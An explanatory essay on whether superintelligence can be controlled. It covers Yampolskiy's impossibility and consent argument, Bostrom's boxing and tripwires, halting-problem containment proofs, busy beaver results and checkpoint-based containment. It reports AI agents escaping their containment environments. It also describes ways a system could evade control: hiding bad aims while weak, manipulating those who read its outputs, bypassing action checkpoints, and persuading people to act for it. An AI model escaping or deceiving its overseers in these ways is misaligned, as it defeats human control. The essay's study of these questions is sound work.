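# Can Superintelligence Be Governed? Control, Consent and the Claim That Building It Is an Experiment on Humanity

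## What is being claimed about superintelligence, control and consent?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Narrow AI does one job, such as predicting how a protein folds, and artificial general intelligence would match people in most domains. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people could never control a superintelligence and that nobody can meaningfully consent to the risk it would pose. He concludes that building one would be an unethical experiment on everyone alive.

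By December 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. Some had broken out of the environments their developers had built to contain them. In September, Yampolskiy said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that AI systems might begin improving themselves in a self-reinforcing loop around 2027, though he did not know how long this process would take.

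To "govern" superintelligence can mean controlling the system or controlling the people who build it. Controlling the system means that people keep a lasting ability to direct, correct or stop it. Controlling the builders means using laws, institutions and agreements between states to decide who may build what and on which terms. Either kind of control can exist without the other. A state could ban superintelligence without knowing how to control one, and a company could own a perfectly obedient system without being subject to any law.

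Yampolskiy has given up on controlling superintelligence and hopes instead to control the laboratories building it. He told The Great Simplification that a laboratory that stops alone loses its place to a competitor, so he wants the United States and China to press all the leading laboratories to stop together. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which a Stanford lecture on alignment quotes, links these two kinds of control. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

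### Ways to control a system smarter than its makers

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom compares a developer trying to control an AI system to an employer who wants an employee to carry out the employer's wishes. The developer cannot rely on watching how the system behaves, because a clever system with bad aims could behave well while it was weak. That leaves two kinds of methods. Capability control limits what the system can do. Alignment, which Bostrom calls motivation selection, makes the system's aims match what people want, so that it acts well without anyone forcing it.

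*Superintelligence 13*, a chapter guide for an online reading group on the book, goes through the main forms of capability control:

- Boxing keeps contact between the system and the outside world to a minimum. Some contact has to remain, or the system is of no use to anyone.
- Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperation pays, for instance through rewards that cryptography protects from the system's own tampering.
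- Stunting holds back the system's abilities or its information. Too little stunting leaves the danger in place and too much leaves a useless machine, and a strong system may infer a great deal from scraps.
- Tripwires are tests that run without the system's knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some line. Developers can add bait to tempt a badly motivated system into showing itself.

The companion guide *Superintelligence 14* lists four approaches to alignment. Developers could write the right values or rules directly into the system. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics are the famous example, though most of his robot stories show how they go wrong. Developers could give the system aims so modest that it has little reason to interfere with the world, as with an "oracle" that only answers questions. They could specify a procedure for finding out what people value and leave the system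 to carry it out. Or they could start from a mind whose motives are already decent, such as a computer emulation of a human brain, and make it smarter.

Bostrom thought developers could choose a combination of these methods. According to a summary of the book for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, they would have to put whichever methods they chose in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it might have a decisive advantage over them.

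Yampolskiy accepts the division but regards capability control as a way to gain time. He objects to boxing because anyone who studies a boxed system has to read its outputs, and a sufficiently clever system can use those outputs to manipulate the reader.

### Four kinds of control

People who agree that someone should be "in control" may mean very different arrangements. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) distinguishes four, using the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!"

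- Explicit control: the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Voice assistants such as Siri take commands about this literally.
- Implicit control: the car stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. The system has some common sense but is still trying to follow the order.
- Aligned control: the car drives on to the next rest stop, because its model of the passenger suggests that the passenger probably needs a toilet.
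- Delegated control: the car does not wait for an order. It stops at the gym, because the system has concluded that a workout would do the passenger good.

The passenger has less say in each successive arrangement. If control means a lasting ability to direct, correct or stop a system, then a passenger under delegated control has lost it, even if the workout is good for them. Aligned control is a difficult middle case because a system that acts on what people really want will sometimes refuse their orders. *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, Taylor & Francis' announcement of Yampolskiy's 2024 book, quotes his summary of the difficulty: "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both."

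Yampolskiy argues from the example that a machine that obeys people will sometimes follow contradictory or malicious orders, because people are a danger to themselves and to others. A machine that overrules them may keep them safe, but then they are no longer in charge. He also considers a fifth arrangement, in which person and machine merge, and expects it to end in machine control once the human brain becomes the slow part of the combination.

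### The argument, step by step

In UofL News' *Q&A* (2024), an interview with his university's news service, Yampolskiy summarized his case about consent. He said that eight billion people are part of an experiment to which they never agreed, and that "they cannot give meaningful consent because nobody understands what they are consenting to". His full argument, which also draws on his work on control, is as follows.

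1. People cannot keep a superintelligence under control.
2. People cannot predict what a superintelligence would do, or understand why it does it.
3. So the people whom it would affect cannot give informed consent, which is free agreement by someone competent who knows and understands the risks.
4. To expose people to a grave risk without their consent is to run an unethical experiment on them.
5. So nobody should build a superintelligence.

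Premise 1 concerns the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Yampolskiy grants that a programmer can check a fixed tic-tac-toe program line by line and control it completely. For a superintelligence, he demands perfect safety, because he thinks partial safety is worthless when human extinction is at stake. He compares the search for perfect safety to the search for a perpetual motion machine. His often-repeated estimate that the odds of extinction are above 99 percent is another way of saying that such safety is impossible. He told The Great Simplification that the individual nines do not correspond to anything in a model.

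Yampolskiy uses "predict" in premise 2 to mean working out, precisely and consistently, which actions a system will take. He claims people cannot do this for a superintelligence even if they know its final goals, though rough statistical forecasts may still beat chance. His example of a predictable system is a program that books flights. Testers can list the ways it might fail, such as choosing a departure after the date on which the traveller has to arrive, and check each one. He sees no way to draw up such a list for a system that does new physics. Neural networks are also hard to understand because each is essentially a huge table of numbers. A researcher may find that one entry responds to pictures of faces and still not know how the network as a whole reaches a decision. A superintelligence might offer an explanation, but people might not be clever enough to follow it.

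Premise 2 separately supports premises 1 and 3. In slides for Kentucky's legislature, Yampolskiy (2023) listed explainability and predictability among the "Tools for Controllability", along with the ability to verify a system and to communicate with it unambiguously. He reasons that if people lack those tools, they also lack control, which supports premise 1. Premise 2 supports premise 3 because a person who agrees to something that nobody can describe has not given informed consent.

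Premise 3 therefore does not depend on premise 1. Even if premise 1 were false and a company kept its superintelligence perfectly obedient, people outside the company would not know what the owners would ask it to do or what its inventions would lead to. Nate Hagens, the host of the podcast, put a version of this point to Yampolskiy, saying that if the builders did work out how to control the system, "a couple humans" would control everything.

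A weaker form of premise 3 does not need premise 2 either. Yampolskiy says both that people *have not* consented and that they *cannot*. Better forecasts might make consent possible, but the complaint that people have not consented would stand until somebody asked them.

Premise 4 is a moral claim, so no result in computer science could establish or refute it. It requires only a grave risk, which is much less than the certain disaster Yampolskiy expects. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once suggested a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. Someone who believes that figure thinks control will probably hold, or at least that losing it will probably not be fatal, but can still object that nobody asked the people exposed to the risk.

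Two arguments lead to this conclusion, and each requires an assumption that is not on the list. The first is based on loss of control, and it supports a ban only if an uncontrolled superintelligence would do terrible harm. Yampolskiy concedes in the 2022 paper that losing control does not necessarily mean an existential risk, only that people are no longer in charge. The second is based on consent. It does not require premise 1, but it assumes that no benefit, however large, could make up for the lack of consent.

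How long a ban should last also depends on the premises. It has to be permanent if control is impossible, but if the only problem is that nobody has shown how to control superintelligence, a pause until somebody does is enough. Yampolskiy's position has hardened. In the UofL News interview, he opposed building general superintelligence until a company or scientist could prove that a safety mechanism works at any level of intelligence. By September 2026 he was saying, "A pause is not enough."

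### A short history of the control problem

People have worried about superintelligence for about as long as there have been computers. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. Turing mentioned one method of control, "turning off the power at strategic moments", and added that even if it worked, people should feel greatly humbled as a species.

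The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its modern form. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An article in Gizmodo points out that writers who quote this line often drop the condition. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, where Good wrote that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1962 he had proposed that there should eventually be only one such machine,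 under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict.

Bostrom's book brought the problem to a wide public half a century later. By then Yampolskiy had already published on the confinement of AI systems, in 2012, and Yampolskiy (2013) had compared the dangers of superintelligence with those of human cloning and of medical experiments that the law bans or restricts. By his own account, he spent almost a decade looking for ways to control such systems and gave up after examining the necessary tools one by one.

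Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argued that humanity cannot stay safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it, and the 2022 journal article makes the same argument. Both begin with the complaint that nobody had checked whether controlling advanced AI is an unsolvable problem, though computer scientists normally make that check before spending resources on a solution. Yampolskiy collected the opinions of researchers who thought control was possible and of those who did not, and found no rigorous proof on either side. He then offered arguments, and proofs where he could, that it is impossible. His 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, made the case at full length. In the announcement from Taylor & Francis, he says nobody will find a safe design for superintelligence because "no such design is possible", but he also asks for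 more money and effort for safety research, arguing that people can still make AI safer.

### Who accepts which parts

Yampolskiy's best-known allies make a weaker claim than his premise 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025 and called for a worldwide halt to large-scale development of general AI. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". This forecast is about present methods and does not rule out better ones. Yudkowsky has said that he would feel relaxed about humanity's chances with 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failed attempts. Others accept the stronger claim. An opinion piece in Scientific American, for example, cites the 2022 paper as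 showing that the control problem has no solution.

Yampolskiy's own survey includes several researchers who dispute premise 1. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the safety problem could be solved well enough to go ahead, though not easily. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it is impossible, unless they produce a proof. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter agreed that controlling a much more intelligent system against its will may be nearly impossible, but noted that its designers choose its goals to begin with.

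Some early critics of Bostrom doubted that superintelligence posed a special problem. According to *Superintelligence 13*, the science writer Brian Clegg thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to ways of switching an AI off, if need be by shutting down the power station. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, expected engineers to correct AI systems whenever people disliked the systems' decisions, as they would with any other machine. The economist Robin Hanson argued that people trust their neighbours, without knowing whether they share the same values, because both live under the same laws. He thought it mattered more to bring AI systems under those laws than to give them the right values.

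## Do mathematical results prove that a superintelligence cannot be controlled?

No published theorem proves that people cannot control a superintelligence, though some sound as if they do. One that appeared in a journal in 2021 shows that no single procedure can sort every possible program into safe and unsafe. Somebody might still build one particular superintelligence and prove it safe. Many popular summaries wrongly described the theorem as showing that nobody could design a complex AI system without unintended consequences.

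### The halting problem

Some programs eventually finish, while others run forever, for instance because they keep repeating the same step. The halting problem is to determine, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will ever stop. Running the program doesn't always settle this, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem for every program and every input.

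The usual proof works by contradiction. Suppose a program, Halt, always predicted correctly whether a program would stop or loop forever. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, which runs Halt on Contrary's own text, then loops forever if Halt predicts that Contrary will stop, and stops if Halt predicts a loop. Halt is wrong about Contrary in both cases, so a Halt that is always right cannot exist.

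Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no single program answers the yes-or-no question correctly for every possible input. Many individual cases are still easy to decide. For example, a program that only prints one line obviously halts.

### The containment proof

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used Turing's result to argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible. The journal version, published in 2021, has the same proof. They generously assume that somebody has already written a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. The proof goes as follows.

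1. Harm(R, D) is a function that takes a program R and its input D. It returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people and FALSE if it would not.
2. Control(R, D) calls Harm. It blocks R if the answer is TRUE and lets R run if the answer is FALSE.
3. HaltHarm(T, I) is a program that anyone could write. It runs some program T on an input I, and when T has finished, it runs HarmHumans(), a routine that certainly harms people. T itself has no contact with the outside world, so running T hurts nobody.
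4. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts on I, and only then. If T runs forever, the harmful routine never starts.
5. Anyone who had Harm could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether T halts on I, for every T and every I. Turing proved that no program can do this, so no version of Harm is right about every program and input. Control needs Harm, so it cannot exist either.

The proof is sound, but it concerns programs in general, and a superintelligence is one program. To apply the proof to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could simulate a universal Turing machine, a machine able to run any program it is given. They also assume that the superintelligence's input, the state of the world, could include any such program, and that the superintelligence has at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm solves every instance of the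 containment problem.

The step from the proof to a real superintelligence is weaker than the proof itself. Ordinary programming languages can also express any program, and the paper quotes Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, replies that a person could in principle work through any program by hand, but people have reasons for choosing which ones to work through. Engineers could likewise build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. CSER doubts that anyone would call a system superintelligent if it spent its time running arbitrary programs.

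Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people use their phones every day without trouble, even though nobody can prove that opening an app will not set off a chain of events that ends in a missile launch. They also accept that approximate solutions are possible. In the best case, a checker would have an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero.

### Rice's theorem

The core of the containment proof is a theorem that predates the debate about AI. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of its behavior, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. For example, no general procedure can tell whether a program accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should, or whether two programs halt on the same inputs. Harming people is another such property. So is displaying superintelligence,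 from which Alfonseca and colleagues infer that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived.

Rice's theorem applies to what programs do, not to how they are written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of checking whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which a program can do by counting. Developers can therefore require a form of program that makes certain unsafe behaviour impossible, and then check only the form.

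In one recent version of the argument, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) use Turing's theorem and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They conclude that sufficiently general AI cannot be perfectly aligned, and they propose a population of AI agents with different aims that keep one another in check. In their experiment, language models debated ten ethical topics, with some agents cast as contrarians. The contrarians changed the opinions of open models far more often than those of proprietary ones. This result shows how easily chatbots change their stated views. It doesn't support the mathematical claim, which has the same limits as Rice's theorem.

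### Proving one program safe

CSER draws a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet anyone can learn a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable, and researchers have proved that a whole operating system does what its specification requires. A precisely stated property of a single program either holds or fails, and the difficulty is finding a proof, not undecidability.

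Developers can make proofs easier to find by building the program and its proof together. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose starting from a few operations that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems that have the property by construction. In their simplest example, the property is halting. One layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, so it always finishes, and so does a stack of such layers.

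Melo and colleagues then add a judge, a function that checks each input and output of the network and approves or rejects the output. If the judge rejects it, the system returns a prepared answer that the judge is known to approve. The system therefore never returns a bad output, where "bad" means one the judge would reject. The prepared answers make the system less accurate, and running the judge takes time. The guarantee breaks if someone puts the network in a loop, as developers do when they turn a language model into an agent, because the loop may never produce an output. They therefore require a limit on the number of steps.

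A more general device is a cautious filter, which lets a program run only if it finds a proof, within a set time, that the program is harmless. Such a filter is computable, and it never lets a harmful program through as long as its axioms are sound and its definition of harm is right. The containment proof does not rule it out, because the filter also blocks some harmless programs. HaltHarm shows how this works.

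| What the program T inside HaltHarm does | Does HaltHarm harm anyone? | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Prints one line and stops | Yes | Blocks it |
| Repeats one instruction forever | No | Finds a short proof and lets it run |
| Looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one | Only if such a number exists | Blocks it, unless it can prove that there is none |

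The last row is Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and was still unsolved in 2025. If the conjecture is true, the program is harmless, but the filter still blocks it because there is no proof.

The filter even works on a program designed to fool it. Melo and colleagues describe an adversarial AI that, like Contrary, runs the checker on its own code and misbehaves if the checker approves. No proof from sound axioms can show that this program is harmless, because the filter would then approve it and the program would do harm. The filter therefore finds no proof and blocks the program. The program would have behaved well if run, so the filter has blocked another harmless program.

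Rice's theorem guarantees that any such filter blocks some harmless programs, but it does not establish whether useful programs are among them. At present the filter would block useful programs, including every large language model, because nobody has a proof that any of these models is harmless.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, also recommends that each output of an AI system come with its own proof, but bases the advice on a theorem that does not support it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proves that a fixed proof system can never establish that a case both complies with a safety policy and has a complexity above some threshold, and concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every complex case that complies. But the theorem follows entirely from the limit on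 proving complexity, which Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974, and would hold even if compliance were trivial to check. A verifier can, for example, confirm that a car stayed below 30 kilometres an hour however complicated the record of the drive is.

### The five-state busy beaver

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated how hard such checking is in practice with the busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. The game uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. Each machine has a small number of internal states. At every step, its current state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next.

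In the busy beaver game, S(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any machine with *n* states can take before halting, when started on a blank tape. A machine with *n* states that runs for longer than S(*n*) steps will never halt, so a program that computed S(*n*) for every *n* would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues reported that mathematicians had worked out which Turing machines eventually stop only for machines with fewer than five states. The longest known run of a five-state machine that stops was 47,176,870 steps, but people believed about 40 others ran forever and could not prove it. Alfonseca and colleagues reasoned that if no one could settle the question for machines this small, checking a superintelligence must be harder still. The 2021 version of the paper repeats the figure.

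By 2024 the list was empty. Two years earlier a graduate student, Tristan Stérin, had set up a website where anyone could help, and Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation’s Limits* reported that more than 20 people contributed, most of them without the usual academic credentials. Their proof is written in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how the proof works. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, and the team reduced them to 181,385,789 by leaving out redundant ones. No universal method could settle all of these, so the team wrote many partial ones, each of which could settle a large family of machines. The remaining thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup>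 steps before it settles into an endless loop. The Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

The 1989 record turned out to be the true value. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it. In July 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a volunteer used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to translate nearly the whole proof into Lean, another proof checker, and the proofs for the last two machines followed within days.

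So people can settle every case in a large and strange collection even though the general problem is undecidable, but it is unclear how far this success extends. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* counts 608 unresolved six-state machines as of 30 October 2026, treating equivalent machines as one. Whether one of them, Antihydra, ever halts depends on what happens when a simple arithmetic rule repeats forever, and mathematicians generally find problems of this type very hard. For larger machines, there is a proven limit. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that halts only if a standard set of axioms for mathematics contradicts itself, so by Gödel's theorem no one can prove the value of S(748) from those axioms.

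The comparison with AI is unfair to AI developers in one respect. To find S(5), the team had to deal with every five-state machine, including bizarre ones that no engineer would write. A developer has to deal with only one system and can design it with the proof in mind. But that system would be far larger, and today's developers train networks and then try to find out what they have made, rather than designing them for proof.

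### Finite memory and systems that change themselves

Turing's theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory, but real computers have a limited amount. A computer with *M* bits of memory can be in at most 2<sup>*M*</sup> states. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have returned to an earlier state, and without new input it will repeat the same loop forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable in principle for any real computer.

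In practice this helps little. A computer with a million bits of memory, a tiny amount today, has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible states, too many for any checker to go through. Melo and colleagues add that checking a finite computer this way takes a much bigger computer, which would itself need checking by a still bigger one. They want designers to build systems that provably finish within a manageable number of steps, and suggest something like 2<sup>80</sup>. The journal version of their paper has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). A guarantee of halting makes it decidable whether a system is aligned but, as the earlier version says, does not make the system aligned.

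In reply to them, Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the question is decidable for one fixed, finite system, but says that in the worst case the computation would take far too long. He gives the example of chess, which has around 10<sup>44</sup> positions, too many for anyone to examine. The question is undecidable again for the class of all finite systems, by a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Gumbau Mezquita thinks a safety guarantee has to cover all of them, because an AI that rewrites its own code could turn into any one of them.

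He also has a theorem about such rewriting. It covers any rule that turns a program into its successor and sometimes turns a safe program into an unsafe one. Under some technical conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next step will leave its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general.

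The conclusion goes further than the theorem. A chess program could rewrite its strategy every night but have to pass each move through a legality check that it cannot alter. One short proof would then show that every future version will play only legal moves. Developers could likewise run a new version of a self-modifying AI only if it comes with a similar proof. Gumbau Mezquita could answer that such a system is not fully general, because he counts unrestricted self-modification as part of generality. But nobody has shown that a system needs unrestricted self-modification to outthink people. He also grants that his result "does not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe".

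### Yampolskiy's own arguments

Yampolskiy cites impossibility results from many fields, including a control theory theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby. It holds that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot regulate a superintelligence because they cannot model one. But what a regulator has to model depends on what it has to keep steady. For example, a thermostat regulates a room's temperature without modeling the air molecules.

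The best known of his own arguments is a paradox about explicit control, in which a machine carries out orders literally. If a machine given the order "Disobey!" obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has failed to carry out an order. Either way, it is not under explicit control.

This proves that nothing can carry out every order that can be put into words. The order itself is impossible to carry out, however intelligent the machine is. A dog, a new recruit and the tic-tac-toe program that Yampolskiy considers completely controllable would all fail too. A machine that answers "that order makes no sense" and waits for the next one is still under control.

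Yampolskiy uses a different argument against delegated control, where the machine decides what is good for people. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that these improved people would not be us. The AI would be serving a hypothetical version of humanity whose wishes could conflict with those of the people now alive. This is a serious objection to one proposal, but it does not prove that all such proposals fail. For the intermediate kinds of control, Yampolskiy only asserts that each trades some safety for some control.

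#### Predicting a stronger mind

Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) gives a short proof that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do. A person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This is a contradiction, because a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

At most, this shows that nobody can predict *all* of a superintelligence's decisions unaided. Predicting them also doesn't require being equally smart if the person has help. For example, someone who runs a copy of a chess program on a second computer can predict the program's moves without being able to play chess.

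People rarely need to predict a system's exact action to keep it safe. Yampolskiy's own example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. Its developers did not know which move it would make next, but they could predict that it would try to win and that every move would be legal. Yampolskiy accepts that people can often foresee a system's goal and the general outcome. Safety is similar to legality, because it requires only that an action fall within an acceptable set. Foreseeing the outcome is not reassuring by itself, however, since a beginner playing a modern chess program can foresee losing.

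#### Partial safety

Yampolskiy's remaining argument is that safety must be perfect. If he is right that partial safety is worthless, even the tiny error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues allow would make efforts to control a superintelligence fail.

Arithmetic can show whether a small risk must grow into a certainty, though not how much risk is acceptable. If the chance of disaster is one in 1,000 every year, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century and about a 37 percent chance of surviving a millennium. Given enough time, disaster is practically certain. But the yearly risk could fall. If it starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total chance of disaster never reaches 2 percent. Yampolskiy's argument therefore needs a reason to think that the risk will not fall, and the impossibility of perfect safety does not provide one.

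Yampolskiy's own statements are sometimes less absolute. In 2020 he wrote that a system with some capability sacrificed for control "can still be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt, who thinks that a superintelligence would exploit any hole in its safeguards, describes a friendly argument with him in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. Yampolskiy told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1 percent to perhaps 2 percent, and that this could be better than nothing. This is a very pessimistic forecast, but it is inconsistent with a proof that control is impossible, which would put the chance at zero.

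### Harm without a definition

Defenders of the impossibility claim can make a better reply than any of these proofs by pointing out that a proof of safety needs an exact statement of what the system must not do. "Never play an illegal move" is exact because the rules of chess are complete, but "never harm people" is not. Somebody would have to decide whether a medicine that cures thousands and kills three harms people, and whether a true report that starts a panic does. Melo and colleagues, who are optimistic about proofs, say that the main practical difficulty of their filter is defining the judge.

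The definition would also have to cover the world. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that formal verification, the practice of proving programs correct, works for restricted programs with restricted inputs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence would have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. People want such a system to deal with epidemics, poverty and climate change, which it could not do if they shielded it from the world. It might also act using facts that nobody else knows. Yampolskiy cites an analogy from MIRI researchers that the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth, although both consisted of human beings.

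CSER partly agrees. It expects complex programs to have unintended consequences in practice and calls this "a great potential source of risk". It denies only that predicting a program's consequences is impossible in principle.

The reply is strong, but it changes the claim. It describes a problem that nobody knows how to solve, whereas a theorem would have to show that nobody ever could. Yudkowsky, though pessimistic about present methods, has warned against confusing a mathematical proof of impossibility with the feeling "I can't see any way to do that", and says he has only ever used the word "impossible" in the second sense. Calling friendly AI theoretically impossible makes a claim about every possible design for a mind, including those that nobody has thought of. "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier," he writes. Yampolskiy quotes the warning with approval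 and says that he aims for the mathematical kind of impossibility, but his arguments do not establish it.

Yudkowsky adds that humans are minds too, and that some of them are nice. This is evidence against the claim that no mind could be well disposed towards people, but it does not show that a weaker mind could stay in charge of a stronger one, which premise 1 rules out. There is no example of this involving a superintelligence, so whether it is possible remains an open question.

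### AI with provable guarantees

Some researchers want to close it by building AI systems that come with proofs. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) lists the three things that such a system needs:

- a safety specification in a formal language, which states what must not happen;
- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

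The guarantee can be absolute or a proven upper limit on the probability of failure. If the world behaves differently from the model, the system is supposed to switch to a safe state by itself.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, describes several ways to build AI systems with formal guarantees. One is to extract what a trained network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which people know how to verify. This works only for some kinds of knowledge. A physicist who has worked out how to steer a rocket can usually write the method as a program, but she could not write one for how she recognises her mother's face. Another way is to build large systems from small verified parts. The agenda also suggests guaranteeing only some modules, which would leave less for people to control. It acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees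 "remain challenging to construct".

Gumbau Mezquita regards all such methods as permanent sacrifices. He says a developer who wants a guarantee must give up some of the system's generality, accept that verification may take impossibly long, or settle for an inexact guarantee. Supporters of these methods could agree with nearly all of that. Engineers make the same trade when they build a bridge for a stated maximum load. The dispute is over whether a system restricted in this way could still be worth building, and whether a competitor would build the unrestricted version anyway.

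*Containment Verification* (2026) proves guarantees for AI agents that hold whether or not the underlying model is aligned. Every action that affects the outside world has to pass through a checkpoint, and the proof covers what the checkpoint lets through. The guarantee fails if the agent has any way around the checkpoint, such as direct network access, a flaw in the operating system or a hardware fault. It also applies only to a mathematical model of the software, which may differ from the software that runs. The proof can even pass every check while nothing monitors the agent's safety at run time.

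The guarantee does not cover truthfulness, deception or manipulation, because a checkpoint for actions does not interpret the system's words. The checkpoint could stop an agent from deleting a file, but not from persuading the file's owner to delete it.

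## How well can people oversee systems more capable than themselves?

People can often tell whether someone has done a job properly even if they could not do it themselves. A hard Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute or two. If checking is generally easier than producing, people, or tools they trust, could check and correct the work of a system far cleverer than they are. This works very well when somebody can state exactly what counts as success, but the evidence is much less encouraging when nobody can.

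### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and it filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Someone reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to read it. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

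They could work so fast because Alpöge had released a formal proof, written for the proof checker Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do this by hand, but there are so many steps that people leave it to a computer. Each step is tiny, such as replacing an expression with another that an earlier step has shown to be equal. A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects every step, so nobody has to trust Claude or follow its reasoning.

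The communities confirmed four things:

- The Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it. People had written this statement for Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it in a journal more than a year before anyone had a proof.
- Lean can process all the files without errors. Dozens of people tried it and got the same result.
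- The theorem that the files prove is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent comparison tools agreed on this.
- Every step is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, went through an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not have tampered with.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it relies on no other unproved assumption.

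Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not fully prove. Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the theorem was true before they fully understood the proof. Yampolskiy counts explainability among the tools that people need for control, but they did not need it for this task.

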